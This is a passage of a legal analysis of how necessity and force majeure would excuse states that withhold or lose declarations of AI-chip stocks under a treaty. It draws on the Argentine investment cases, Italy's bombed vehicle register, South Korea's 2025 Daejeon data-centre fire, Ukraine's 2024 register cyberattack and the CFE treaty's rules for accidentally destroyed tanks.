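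The Continental Casualty tribunal moved further from the general plea of necessity. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* explains that the tribunal took the meaning of "necessary" from World Trade Organization law, which uses the word in its exceptions to trade rules. Under that approach, a measure can be necessary without being indispensable, provided the state had no reasonably available alternative that would have interfered less with its obligations. According to Investment Treaty News, the tribunal found one of Argentina's measures unnecessary, awarded US$2.8 million plus interest for it, and dismissed all the other claims.

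The annulment committees did not settle how the clause and the plea relate. Peterson (2010) reported in *Major New Development in Argentine Crisis Case at ICSID* that a committee had annulled the Sempra award on 29 June 2010 because the arbitrators had failed to apply Article XI. Singh (2010), in *Necessity in Investor-State Arbitration*, called the decision central to the subject but thought it "leaves much to be desired". A month later, the Enron committee instead thought the tribunal was entitled to treat the clause and the plea as interchangeable, and objected only that the tribunal had not properly applied the conditions of either. *Two Takes on the Enron ICSID Annulment Decision* (2010) quotes Peterson's observation that the annulments had created uncertainty for investors' disputes with Argentina.

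The tribunals agreed that Argentina could not decide for itself whether its measures were necessary. Some treaties give a state that power by permitting measures "which it considers necessary", as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade does for security. Article XI does not include this wording. In an arms or AI treaty, such wording could determine whether anyone may question a state's decision to withhold its declaration.

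### Why LG&E excused Argentina for only seventeen months

Argentina's legislature declared an emergency in January 2002 and kept extending it. The LG&E tribunal declined to use those dates. It distinguished the declared emergency from the actual one, noting that Argentina had spent more time under declared emergencies than outside them. It dated the actual emergency from 1 December 2001, when the government limited bank withdrawals, to 26 April 2003, when President Néstor Kirchner was elected.

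Argentina's obligations resumed the next day. Argentina should then have restored the tariff system or compensated LG&E. It did neither, so it had to pay damages even though it had won on necessity. IAReporter's *Looking Back* puts the sum at more than US$50 million.

The arbitrators also disagreed over who should bear the losses during the emergency, a question the International Law Commission had left open. The LG&E tribunal held that the investor should bear them, while the CMS tribunal thought that a state would owe compensation even if its plea of necessity succeeded.

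Using an election to mark the end of the crisis is somewhat arbitrary, and the economy was improving well before the vote, but the method is sound. By the same reasoning, a state that withholds a declaration in wartime could not prolong its excuse by keeping an emergency decree in force.

### Keeping sites secret from an attacker

Suppose a treaty requires every party to declare by 31 March how many AI chips it holds and the coordinates of each store. In January a hostile neighbour destroys one of the five stores a state listed in its last declaration. In March the state reports the 16,000 chips in its four other stores but not the stores' coordinates, saying that it fears further attacks. Iran has made a related security argument about its nuclear sites since the attacks of 2025.

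The state has a stronger case than Hungary on the danger, because a missile strike on a listed site is a kind of evidence the Hungarian Academy never had. A cabinet paper warning that the neighbour "might" attack would not be enough by itself. Proving the danger may be awkward for the state, since its best evidence could be intelligence it does not want to show a tribunal.

The state must also show that the declaration adds to the danger. A large data centre uses a lot of power and is visible from the air, so the neighbour may already know where it is, in which case leaving it off the list would not protect it. The argument is stronger for spare chips in an unmarked warehouse, which the neighbour is less likely to have found.

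The closest precedent for the "only way" condition is the International Court of Justice's 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. According to the extract in the United Nations' collection, the Court was not convinced that building the wall "along the route chosen" was the only means of protecting Israel. It examined the specific route, not just whether Israel needed protection. By the same reasoning, a state that leaves out four sets of coordinates must justify each omission and cannot rely on a general need for secrecy.

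The first alternative is confidential filing, in which the state gives the coordinates to the inspectorate, which passes only the totals to the other parties. The inspectorate may leak the coordinates, or an intruder may break into its computers, but the state could reduce the risk by delivering a paper file to a few named inspectors. If the inspectorate published last year's confidential list by mistake, however, the state has good reason to doubt that confidential filing would work.

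If a treaty requires the inspectorate to send every declaration to every party, confidential filing would itself breach the treaty and so would not be a lawful alternative. Even then, if telling the inspectorate alone would have kept the sites safe, necessity might excuse hiding the coordinates from the neighbour but not from the inspectorate.

The state could also delay its declaration, if the treaty allows an extension or the other parties grant one. The other parties will worry that the state will use the extra time to move chips and then write a declaration to match. To address this, the state can prepare the full declaration in March, encrypt it, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. When the danger has passed, the state releases the file and the others check it against the code. The fingerprint cannot prove that the original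 figures were true, but it prevents the state from changing them later without being noticed.

A third option is managed access, in which inspectors visit a site under restrictions that protect its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it during inspections that one state demands of another. In this example, escorts might take the inspectors' phones, drive them to a store in a closed vehicle, and let them count the chips and check serial numbers without learning where they are. Managed access is slow and expensive, but the gravel and water treatment would also have cost Hungary more. It may fail if the roads are under fire or the convoy would lead the attacker to the store.

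The state will find it hard to satisfy the "only way" condition unless it has tried these alternatives. A state that asks for confidential filing in February, is refused, offers a supervised count and then withholds the coordinates has a record that a tribunal can assess. If it stays silent, it is roughly in the position of Hungary, which abandoned Nagymaros while its partner was still offering terms.

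The plea could also fail if the state helped to create the danger, for example by attacking its neighbour first or putting its chip store inside a missile base. The other parties may add that the state signed the treaty knowing that a list of coordinates would be useful to an enemy. That argument is strong if the neighbour was already hostile when the state signed, but weaker if the threat arose later from an unexpected change.

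Necessity also depends on the other parties' interests. The Court did not rule on this condition in the Danube case because Hungary had already failed to meet others. Under a treaty meant to reveal a secret build-up, hiding a few hundred old chips might do little harm, but hiding most of a large stock could defeat the treaty's purpose.

A false declaration is much harder to defend than an open refusal. Suppose the state reports that its four stores are empty. Leaving out the coordinates would have hidden the sites equally well in most cases, so the lie was not the only way to protect them. The state's best answer is that the enemy would infer from an admitted gap that there is something to look for. But the enemy could learn the same from last year's total, and the state could have told the inspectorate the truth in confidence.

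The lie also does more damage to the other parties, who may cut back their own defences because they believe it. It makes necessity harder to prove as well, because the state cannot plead necessity without revealing the lie and so will probably do so only after somebody has caught it. A state that withholds information openly can plead necessity at once and let others test the plea while the evidence is fresh.

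## Italy's bombed data centre: records destroyed by attack or fire

Unlike Hungary and Argentina, which chose to break their obligations, Italy argued that it had no choice because a bomb had destroyed the records it needed for a required annual report. In 1985 the Court of Justice of the European Communities (now the CJEU) held that such an attack may excuse a missing report, but only for as long as a normally diligent administration needs to rebuild what it lost. A fire at South Korea's government data centre in September 2025 is a good modern test of that rule. South Korea has not pleaded the fire as an excuse under any treaty, but its auditors have since established why data was lost and which precautions were missing.

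### Six letters from Italy

In June 1978 the European Community required its members to send the Commission, its executive body, statistics on goods carried by road every year from 1979. Each state had to cover vehicles registered on its territory, on journeys at home ("national transport") and abroad ("international transport"). It could choose its own method if the results for total tonnage were good enough. Statisticians often produce such figures by asking the keepers of a sample of lorries what the lorries carried, and they need a vehicle register to draw the sample.

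Italy lost its register before the first year began. On 5 December 1978, l'Unità (1978), the Italian Communist Party's newspaper, reported that terrorists had attacked the vehicle authority's computer centre in Rome on 3 December. The later judgment contains two inconsistent dates for the attack. The Italian government told the Court that it happened at the end of 1979, which cannot be right because Italy had written to the Commission about it on 18 January 1979. The Court itself put the attack before the date of that letter.

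Over the next three years Italy sent the Commission six letters, which appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgement of the Court, Commission/Italy, Case 101/84* (1985):

| Date | What Italy told the Commission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 1979 | It could not meet the deadlines for national transport | Bomb attack and loss of the vehicle register |
| 12 September 1979 | It could not make national returns until January 1980 | None recorded |
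| 8 November 1979 | It could make international returns from 1979, but only partial ones | None recorded |
| 9 September 1980 | It could not make the national return for 1980 | The bomb attack again |
| 3 April 1981 | It could not apply the directive | Lack of staff and an overloaded computer centre |
| 26 February 1982 | It had no idea when complete national returns would be possible | None recorded |

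Italy responded well at first. Less than seven weeks after the attack, it told the Commission what had happened and which return would be late, and by the autumn it had given a new date and offered part of the data. By April 1981, however, it was attributing the delay to staff shortages and busy computers, ordinary problems that a government can usually solve by hiring people and renting machines. The bombing may have caused the computer centre's overload, but Italy would have had to show that, and it never did.

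The Commission opened proceedings in June 1982. It accepted that the bombing was force majeure and invited Italy to comment, but Italy did not reply. In August 1983 the Commission gave Italy two months to comply, and Italy again did not reply. Italy later told the Court that it had hired private firms to collect the data. Much of the national data still needed correcting, and Italy could not predict when it would be ready. Officials were still studying how to collect any data on lorries carrying their owners' goods abroad.

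### How long a bomb excuses a missing report

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Italy on 11 July 1985, more than six years after the attack. It accepted that the bombing "may have constituted a case of force majeure". But the excuse could last only as long as "an administration showing a normal degree of diligence" would need to replace the equipment and to collect and prepare the data, so Italy could not rely on the bombing years later.

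Under this test, the Court considers how long a competent ministry would have taken, not how long the state actually took, so a ministry that leaves the ruins untouched for two years gains nothing from the delay. The Court did not say when Italy's excuse ran out, because so much time had passed that it did not need to. It also left open whether the missing return for 1979 was excusable.

Italy's own estimates suggest that it had a good excuse for missing the first deadlines, a weak one for the 1980 return and none after that. According to l'Unità, the head of the vehicle authority, Gaetano Danesi, said the day after the attack that staff could recover most of the tapes holding licence and registration data and retype the rest from surviving records. He hoped to finish in four or five months, by about May 1979. Compiling freight statistics takes longer than restoring a list of vehicles, and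 in September the ministry was aiming for January 1980. A tribunal could use the same method for a lost inventory, since a state cannot easily disown an estimate its officials made in the first week. It should allow for some optimism, because officials often make such estimates before they know the full damage.

Neither the Commission nor the Court examined whether Italy should have protected the centre better. Communist deputies asked in parliament why nobody had been guarding it when armed groups had announced that they would attack computer centres and had already attacked three. The deputies were political rivals of the ministers, and their party's newspaper printed the complaint, but the point is serious. The Commission conceded that the attack was unforeseeable, but under Article 23 of the ILC Articles, another party to a treaty might dispute that.

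That concession would be harder to obtain today. *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터* (Yoon, 2026), a Korean news report on data centres as war targets, describes a Ukrainian drone strike on a Yandex data centre in Russia's Vladimir region on 11 October 2026, days after strikes at Sasovo and Kaluga. A state at war can hardly call such an attack unforeseen. It could still plead force majeure, because Article 23 also covers an irresistible force, but the other parties would ask why it kept its only register in an obvious target.

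### A ruling under Community law

The Italian case is not a direct precedent for other treaties, because the Court applied European Community law, which has its own notion of force majeure. In *Anthony McNicholl Ltd And Others v Minister For Agriculture*, a 1988 case about beef exports, the Court said that force majeure "does not presuppose absolute impossibility". It requires abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances whose consequences nobody could have avoided even with all due care. An Advocate General, one of the lawyers who advise the Court, collected similar rulings in an opinion available on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, several of which use the phrase "abnormal difficulties". The Court applied a stricter test in *Van Gend en Loos v Commission*, a 1984 customs case, where it required an event that made performance "objectively impossible".

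Article 23 requires material impossibility, so the Italian ruling is more useful against a state than for it. If years of delay were inexcusable under a test that sometimes accepts abnormal difficulties, they would also be inexcusable under a stricter one. But the Court's concession about the first months may not apply under Article 23. Italy's lorries were still operating in 1979, and the ministry could perhaps have surveyed haulage firms without the register. The results would have been poorer, but a state that can still produce poor figures has not shown material impossibility.

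The two bodies of law agree more closely on when the excuse ends. Under Article 27, the state must comply again as soon as the impossibility ends, and a state that prolongs the impossibility by failing to act has helped to cause it. The conduct of a diligent administration is therefore a reasonable standard outside Europe too, although no general rule requires a tribunal to use it.

### What burned in Daejeon

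South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs data centres for ministries and other public bodies. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at its Daejeon centre were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor computer room when one sparked. The room burned out. All 709 government systems at the centre stopped, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, a plan by the National AI Strategy Committee (2026) for overhauling the government's computing.

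Three days later the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 systems that the fire had damaged directly, according to Lee (2025) in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. On 15 October only 309 of the 709 systems were working, according to The Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*. The National AI Strategy Committee records that staff had restored 693 by 14 November and the last 16, which they moved to a centre in Daegu, by 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

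The fire also interrupted the compiling of official statistics, the kind of work Italy had failed to do. Two weeks later, South Korea's statistics ministry (2025) had nine of its 16 public systems running.

Restoring a system does not necessarily restore its data. G-Drive, the internal cloud where officials stored their work files, had no backup, and The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"* (2025) put the loss at 858 terabytes. Early reports suggested that G-Drive was an exception. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* stated that the other 95 destroyed systems had backups.

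The state auditors' findings in September 2026 were worse. *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (Kim, 2026), a newspaper account of those findings, reports that the centre had also left the fire agency's large data collection out of its backups, and that this data was permanently lost. For 237 of the 709 systems, the centre kept the backup in the same computer room as the original data, which protects against a broken disk but not against a fire.

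Only 54 systems had disaster recovery (arrangements to restore a service from another site), and staff used seven of these after the fire. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server elsewhere, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Officials therefore had to buy new machines and restore much of the data by hand.

This matters less for a treaty declaration than for a public service. Issuing certificates to thousands of people a day requires working servers, but a ministry needs only the list to report its chips, and it can open that on a laptop. If a copy of the register survived in another city, the state would probably need only a few days to make its declaration, and it could not claim 95 days merely because the government's systems took that long to return.

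### Does a missing backup defeat the plea?

In a hypothetical case, the burnt room held South Korea's only register of AI chips, and a declaration was due on 15 October. The chips themselves were in other buildings and survived. South Korea could not rely on force majeure if its own conduct had substantially contributed to the situation.

The other parties would have plenty of evidence. According to the National AI Strategy Committee, the service had recognised the danger of lithium batteries after a fire at a private data centre in October 2022. In April 2024 it told one public body that a top-priority system could not have disaster recovery until the service had settled its policy. Kim reports that a month later the service refused a fire safety inspection, saying the computer rooms were a security zone. It did not check the qualifications of the workers who moved the batteries. The main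 contractors had passed the job on without permission, and it ended up with two unregistered firms, whose workers switched off only one of the eight battery racks.

South Korea could not easily blame those firms. In *Anthony McNicholl Ltd And Others v Minister For Agriculture*, the beef exporter failed with a similar argument about a dishonest or careless subcontracted haulier. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a private firm's mistake is not automatically an act of the state, but the state's failure to supervise the firm is.

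South Korea could answer that the fire broke out while workers were removing the hazard, as part of an effort begun in 2024 to separate batteries from servers. Good-faith conduct that looks mistaken only in hindsight does not bar the plea, so South Korea has a respectable defence to the charge of causing the fire, although the lack of supervision weakens it.

A state that is not to blame for a fire may still be to blame for keeping no other copy of the register it destroyed. The centre left G-Drive out of its backups because the files were large and unstructured, but a chip register would be small and structured. At a kilobyte per chip, a register of a million chips would fill one gigabyte, and an official could carry it to another city on a memory stick. Failing to take such an easy precaution against a known danger looks like a substantial contribution to the loss, rather than a mistake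 visible only in hindsight.

The Italian test refers to a "normal" degree of diligence, but the Court cannot have meant whatever a government usually does, or a government could lower the standard by neglecting everything equally. The fact that only 54 of 709 systems in this administration had disaster recovery therefore does not by itself show that going without it was diligent. Other practice in the same country is a better guide. The state nuclear power company built a recovery centre after an earthquake in 2016 and a typhoon in 2022, aiming to restore its systems within four hours. The National AI Strategy Committee records that the company rehearses by cutting all power to its headquarters without warning. These precautions exceed what a treaty declaration requires, but they make it difficult to argue that a second copy was too much to expect.

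The answer might differ for a poor state with few data centres, or for one that kept copies in two cities and lost both in the same earthquake. Force majeure does not require a state to prepare for every conceivable disaster.

The other parties might also argue that a state without a backup has assumed the risk of losing its records. This argument is weaker than the one about contribution, because the state must have accepted the risk unequivocally and towards those parties. Turning down a domestic request for disaster recovery is an internal budget decision that the other parties would not know about. The argument would succeed if the state had promised them that it would report even if it lost its records. A treaty could avoid the dispute by requiring every party to keep a second copy at a separate site and test it once a year.

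The plea will become harder to win as governments raise their own standards. *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (Choi, 2026) reports that South Korea now wants its most important systems to recover from a disaster within an hour. On 3 December 2026 a government committee approved mandatory safety procedures for moving major data-centre equipment (Telecompaper, *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire*, 2026). It would be unfair to judge the 2025 fire by these later rules, but South Korea could hardly claim after another battery fire that it had no warning.

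### Rebuilding the figures from other records

The other parties still need the figures whether or not the plea succeeds. A diligent state would first count the chips. If they are in 40 known data centres, ten teams that each need two days per site can finish in eight working days. The state might fairly ask for a month to allow for travel and preparation, and it should report each site's totals as they come in.

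A count covers only the sites that officials know about, so the state also needs records of what it should find. Suppliers can provide invoices with models, quantities and often serial numbers. Customs files record imports and exports. Tax files can show which companies bought chips, sold them or wrote them off. From these the state can calculate an expected stock:

expected stock = chips bought − chips exported − chips scrapped

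For example, suppliers' invoices might show 52,000 chips delivered to buyers in the country. If customs files show firms later exported 3,000 and company records show they scrapped 1,500, officials should find 47,500. If they count only 46,900, the state can report that number, explain the calculation and declare that it has not yet found the other 600.

Unlike the burnt register, a foreign manufacturer's records are outside the state's control, so the state cannot alter them. Inspectors can request these records directly and use them to test the state's account of what it lost.

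Each of these records has gaps. An invoice may name a dealer who resold the chips the next day. Customs officers may have recorded a shipment as "servers" without noting how many chips it contained, and chips made in the country never passed through import controls. Tax files are the easiest to misread, because a company can write a chip down to zero in its accounts while the chip is still running. A state that subtracted every such chip as scrapped would underreport its stock, perhaps by thousands. Officials should subtract a chip only if separate evidence, such as a recycler's receipt, shows that it was destroyed.

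The Daejeon centre held systems for many public bodies, and a fire that destroys a chip register could also destroy the customs and tax files in the same building. A state that plans to rebuild its register from those files therefore has to keep them, or copies of them, somewhere else.

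## Ukraine's state registers: records erased or altered by a cyberattack

A cyberattack can erase, lock or subtly alter records without damaging the machines that hold them, so other states may have no ruins to inspect as they would after a fire or bombing. The evidence may also be in systems the state does not want outsiders to see. The attack on the registers of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice in December 2024 raises both problems. Ukraine is not known to have based a treaty plea on the attack, and the registers listed people, companies and property, not weapons or chips, but the facts are still a good test of how force majeure would apply to an inventory.

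### A month of disrupted registers

The ministry manages about 60 state databases. *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*, published by The Record, reports that after the attack on 19 December officials had to record births, marriages and deaths on paper, and sales, leases and mortgages of property stopped. *Ukraine*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on property without access to the real estate register.

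Ukraine blamed Russia. The Security Service of Ukraine said its main line of enquiry was that a hacker group of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible, and it opened a case for violation of the laws and customs of war. Hackers claimed to have attacked National Information Systems, the state-owned company that operated the registers. The ministry stopped working with the company, which was still under criminal investigation in January 2025.

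The justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said the data survived, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. Staff restored the registers in stages, starting with three that notaries use, including those for inheritance and powers of attorney. Online civil registration returned on 4 January and the companies register on 9 January, according to Ukrinform's *Justice Ministry finalizing recovery of databases after Russian cyberattack*. The last critical registers, including the one for real estate, returned on 20 January, 32 days after the attack.

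If the minister was right, the records survived and Ukraine only lost access to them for a month. If a treaty declaration had been due on 31 December and its figures were in the last register to be restored, force majeure might have excused a delay until 20 January, plus the few days a diligent administration needs to compile a report. If the figures were in the companies register, the excuse would have ended eleven days earlier.

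Babel's *Unified State Register services are back up and running after cyberattack* reports that the authorities suspended all the registers for security reasons, so some may have been undamaged. Switching off an undamaged register during an attack is sensible, but it is a choice. Staff may still be able to copy the data to an isolated computer and read it there. The state would have to show that even this was impossible for the register it needed.

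### Foreseeable attacks and irresistible ones

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, lists force majeure among the circumstances precluding wrongfulness. But its rule concerns acts that involve cyber operations, and a victim that misses a reporting deadline has not carried out a cyber operation. States' published positions on international law in cyberspace focus on what attackers may not do and how victims may respond. A state whose register was erased would therefore have to rely mainly on Article 23 of the ILC Articles.

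Ukraine would have trouble calling the attack unforeseen. It had been at war for years, and in 2023 the Russian group Sandworm had broken into Kyivstar, the country's largest telecom operator. The ministry also could not rely on its managers' failure to expect an attack on the registers. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999) shows that the drafters wanted "unforeseen" interpreted objectively. Other states have had warnings too. In January 2025 an attack shut down Slovakia's land registry, and hackers claimed to have breached Russia's, though the Russian agency denied it.

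However, Sir Francis Vallat, a British member of the International Law Commission, thought foreseeability a dangerous test. According to the Commission's *1572e séance* (1979), he doubted that anything was truly unforeseeable, because people can and do predict even earthquakes. His objection is a good answer to anyone who treats a general awareness of hackers as foresight of every attack. But the Commission's later commentary excludes events of an easily foreseeable kind, and an intrusion into a government database is surely of that kind now, even if nobody could have predicted the day or the method.

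The state's better argument is that the attack was irresistible. Article 23 requires an irresistible force *or* an unforeseen event, so the state can admit that it expected an attack and still plead that it could not stop this one. However, when the chairman of the drafting committee introduced the text in 1999, he listed irresistibility and unforeseeability together as essential elements, which would defeat the plea for any expected attack. The adopted text should prevail over his spoken summary, especially as the 2001 commentary also uses "or".

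Some intrusions are probably irresistible, since a foreign intelligence service with months to work and an unknown software flaw to exploit can get into most networks. But the state must also have been unable to prevent the consequences. The Commission's explanation of the earlier draft, quoted in the United Nations collection, required the state to have been unable to "rectify the event" or avert what follows. A state that could have kept an offline copy of its register will therefore find it hard to call the loss irresistible, however skilled the attacker was.

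### When weak security defeats the plea

Almost every successful intrusion exploits some weakness, such as a late software update or an employee who opens a convincing email. If any weakness counted as a contribution by the state, almost no state could plead force majeure after a cyberattack.

The Commission avoided that result when it revised the article. The earlier draft denied the plea to a state that had contributed to the impossibility in any way. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999) shows that James Crawford, the special rapporteur who led the revision, thought this too broad because states often contribute merely as part of a chain of events. The final text excludes the plea only if the state's contribution was substantial. One employee's mistake in trusting a skilful email seems too minor to meet that test, but letting a single administrator's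 password open all 60 databases, with no second check, seems closer to meeting it.

The state's conduct can count against it even if it was lawful. The drafting committee removed the word "wrongful" from this exclusion, and its chairman said the plea would not help a state that brought the situation on itself "either directly or by negligence". A ministry could therefore follow every national rule on computer security and still lose the plea if the rules were far too weak.

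Much would depend on whether the conduct of National Information Systems, a state-owned company, is attributable to Ukraine. State ownership alone does not make it so. But under Article 5 of the ILC Articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of a body that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when the body acts in that capacity. Operating the official record of who owns a house is arguably an exercise of governmental authority, though Ukraine could reply that the company only ran the computers. Even if that reply succeeded, the ministry had a duty to supervise the company.

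The investigation does not prove that the company was negligent. After the attack, officials began drafting a law to require a dedicated network of security specialists for agencies that hold sensitive data. Such reforms do not prove that the earlier defences were inadequate, though the other parties to a treaty would certainly ask why nobody had done this before. A tribunal should be careful with that question, because a state might put off repairs if it feared they would count as a confession. It would do better to ask which precautions were known, affordable and missing on 18 December.

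### Proving an attack without revealing the systems

A state that pleads force majeure has to prove it, but a victim of hacking has good reasons to withhold details. At a press conference, the acting head of the Security Service's cybersecurity department said that "due to the sensitive nature of the situation, we cannot disclose all details", according to Ukrinform's *GRU hackers behind cyberattack on Ukraine’s Ministry of Justice registries*. A month after the attack, officials had not published a detailed analysis.

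Some states have argued that they need not publish such evidence. Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that a state has no legal obligation to disclose the information behind its decision to blame another state for a cyberattack. That position is of limited use to a state pleading force majeure, because Wright was discussing accusations and this state is asking others to excuse its own breach. It can keep its evidence secret, but it may then fail to prove its case.

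The state may not have to identify the attacker, because the acts of third parties can amount to force majeure whether those parties are spies or ordinary criminals. The drafters also deleted the word "external", partly because it might have suggested that the cause must come from outside the country. Ukraine could therefore have proved that somebody had broken in without revealing its sources on the GRU. It would only have had to rule out its own officials, because a state cannot treat their acts as beyond its control.

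Much of the evidence of an outage is public. Lawyers told clients that property deals had stopped, and notaries had a backlog of records to enter. This shows that the registers were down, but not why or whether any records were missing when they came back. To prove the cause, a state could remove passwords and network plans from copies of the damaged disks and access logs, then let a few inspectors examine them in a closed room. It could also hire a forensic firm that the other parties trust.

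In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice asked Britain to produce certain orders. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The Court did not hold the refusal against Britain and decided on the other evidence. A state that withholds its network plans might hope for the same treatment, but it needs enough other evidence for a court to decide in its favour.

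### When nobody knows the register is wrong

Staff may not notice for years that a register has been altered, whereas they notice an erased one as soon as they try to open it. Suppose a state holds 20,000 AI chips, and in January an intruder deletes the entries for 1,500 of them. On 31 March the ministry declares the 18,500 chips still in its register as its complete stock, so its declaration is false even though every official involved is honest.

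The Commission's earlier text would have helped this state. Draft Article 31, in the version that completed its first reading in 1996, applied when an irresistible force or unforeseen external event made it materially impossible for a state to comply, "or to know that its conduct was not in conformity with that obligation". The ministry could have relied on the second part if it had no way of knowing. Tribunals quoted the draft in the *Rainbow Warrior* case and in the dispute between Burundi and a Libyan company, but the state in each case had acted deliberately, so neither tribunal tested the words about knowledge.

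In June 1999, Crawford proposed deleting those words. He called them "confusing and subjective", because international law does not generally require a state to know that it is breaking an obligation. His example was the Corfu Channel case, in which Albania had to be on notice that there were mines in its waters but did not have to know that failing to warn ships was unlawful. The drafting committee adopted a text without the words in July, and the 2001 version also omits them.

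Crawford was objecting to ignorance of the law, but the ministry in the example knows that it must declare all its chips and is ignorant of a fact. Crawford also mentioned an aircraft that strays over a border because of an unforeseen fault in its navigation system, and thought that careful drafting could cover this case if it deserved an excuse. So the record does not show that the Commission meant to abolish the excuse for every innocent mistake of fact.

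The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary gives this reading some support. Its examples of cases where states accepted force majeure include the accidental bombing of neutral territory in the First World War by airmen who had made navigational errors. Such a pilot could physically have flown elsewhere but did not know that he should. The official with the altered register is in much the same position, so it is hard to see why relying on the register could not also qualify as force majeure.

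The precedent is weaker than it appears, however. The Commission admits that it is not always clear whether these cases concerned force majeure or distress. It also cites the bombings of two Swiss towns, La Chaux-de-Fonds in 1915 and Porrentruy in 1917, as examples of negligence, for which the belligerents promised to pay. Its references for the excused errors and the negligent ones overlap, so they do little to distinguish the two.

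The definition of force majeure has also narrowed. In 1979 the Commission wrote that states generally used the plea for "involuntary, or at least unintentional" conduct. In 2001 it described the conduct as involuntary or at least involving "no element of free choice". An official who signs a false declaration in good faith fits the older description, in the sense that he does not mean to mislead anyone, but not the newer one, because nothing forces him to sign.

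Because not knowing is no longer a separate excuse, the state probably has to argue that declaring the true figure was materially impossible. It can argue this if it had no means of finding that figure by the deadline, but not if an ordinary check would have revealed the error. In the example, last year's declaration listed 20,000 chips, and no paperwork shows that anyone exported or scrapped the missing 1,500, so the state should have asked where they went. It would have a much better case if the intruder had swapped the recorded locations of forty chips at two sites, leaving every total unchanged.

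Backups help less against alteration than against erasure. If the system copies the register every night, it also copies the intruder's changes, and within a month all the recent copies may contain them. The state needs older copies that nobody can overwrite, and it needs to compare them with the current register before it files its declaration.

The honest ministry may not need to plead force majeure, depending on the treaty's wording. Lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which require a particular outcome, from obligations of means, which require proper efforts towards it. A duty to declare "all chips" looks like an obligation of result, so the ministry has breached it. If the treaty instead covers only chips "identified after reasonable inquiry", the duty is closer to an obligation of means, and a ministry that made such an inquiry would have no breach to excuse.

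The other parties have reason to be wary of this argument, because a government that wanted to hide 1,500 chips could delete the entries itself and later blame hackers. The other parties would look at who benefited from the change, but an intruder who wants to embarrass a state might well make it under-report, as would a state that wants to cheat. Only evidence from outside the register, such as a supplier's invoices or an old copy held by inspectors, is likely to show which of them changed the entries.

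### Correcting the declaration

In June, an auditor compares the register with suppliers' invoices and finds the 1,500 missing entries. Any excuse the state had in March is now ending, and under Article 27 it must again comply with its obligation. The drafting committee's chairman explained that compliance includes ceasing the wrongful act, so the state can no longer leave its declared figure of 18,500 uncorrected.

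Under Article 29 of the ILC Articles, a breach does not end the duty to perform the obligation, and the other parties still have not received the full inventory the state promised. The state would therefore gain little by arguing that it filed the declaration on a single day, so that the breach was over by 1 April and only its effects continued. The Articles distinguish completed breaches from continuing ones, and which kind this is depends on the treaty.

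Crawford's draft Article 34 *bis* would have expressly required a state relying on one of these excuses to at least inform the other state. The drafting committee postponed the proposal until it had dealt with countermeasures and the settlement of disputes, and the final chapter on excuses contains no such article. A duty to report the alteration itself therefore has to come from the treaty, or from the duty to supply an accurate inventory. Negotiators would do better to state it expressly in the treaty, with a deadline that runs from the discovery of the alteration.

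A careful state would send a first notice within days, before it knows the extent of the damage. The notice would withdraw the claim that the March figure was complete and give the number of entries in doubt. The state would then count the chips, use old copies to work out when the alterations began, and correct every declaration they affected. If the intruder had been in the system for two years, last year's figure may also be wrong.

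States need to take the same care when a register comes back after an outage. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack* reports that notaries' work from the downtime was to be entered in the registers within five business days. When the ministry announced on 20 January that the critical registers were working, staff were still adding data from the weeks offline. A state that based its declaration on a restored register that day could leave out a month of purchases and transfers. It should wait until the backlog has been entered, if the deadline allows, or state the date up to which its figures are complete.

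The parties are likely to dispute when the state discovered the error. Suppose a technician finds the deleted entries on 10 June but tells nobody, and the minister learns of them in September. The technician is a state official, so the state would struggle to claim that it didn't know until September. A suspicion is harder to date, because one odd entry may be a typing mistake. But once officials take the problem seriously enough to order an investigation, they know enough to tell the other parties that the figure is in doubt.

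## Tanks lost to accidents and separatists under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

An army's register can be in order even though one tank on the list has burned out on a training range and another is in the hands of a separatist militia. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE treaty) had a detailed clause for tanks lost in accidents but none for tanks captured by separatists. The parties argued for years without deciding who had to declare the captured weapons.

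The treaty limited the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each December the parties, 30 of them in the 1990s, exchanged declarations of what they held. Russia stopped sending declarations in December 2007 and left the treaty in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended it.

### Credit for a burned tank

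A party with more weapons than its ceiling allowed had forty months to get rid of the excess, and the usual way was laborious. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, the state had to bring each tank to a reduction site with its hull, turret and gun. There it might cut through the barrel close to the breech and slice pieces out of the hull, and it could not refuse to let inspectors watch. A tank that had already burned out on exercise was just as useless, but nobody had destroyed it under supervision. Section IX of the protocol let the state count it anyway, on these terms:

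1. Within seven days of the accident, the state had to tell all the other parties the type of weapon, the date, the approximate place and the circumstances.
2. Within 90 days of that notice, it had to send them documentary evidence, such as the report of an investigation.
3. If anything about the accident was ambiguous, the weapon did not count as reduced until the parties had resolved the matter.
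4. In each category, the state could claim no more than 1.5 per cent of the maximum holding it had notified when the treaty was signed.

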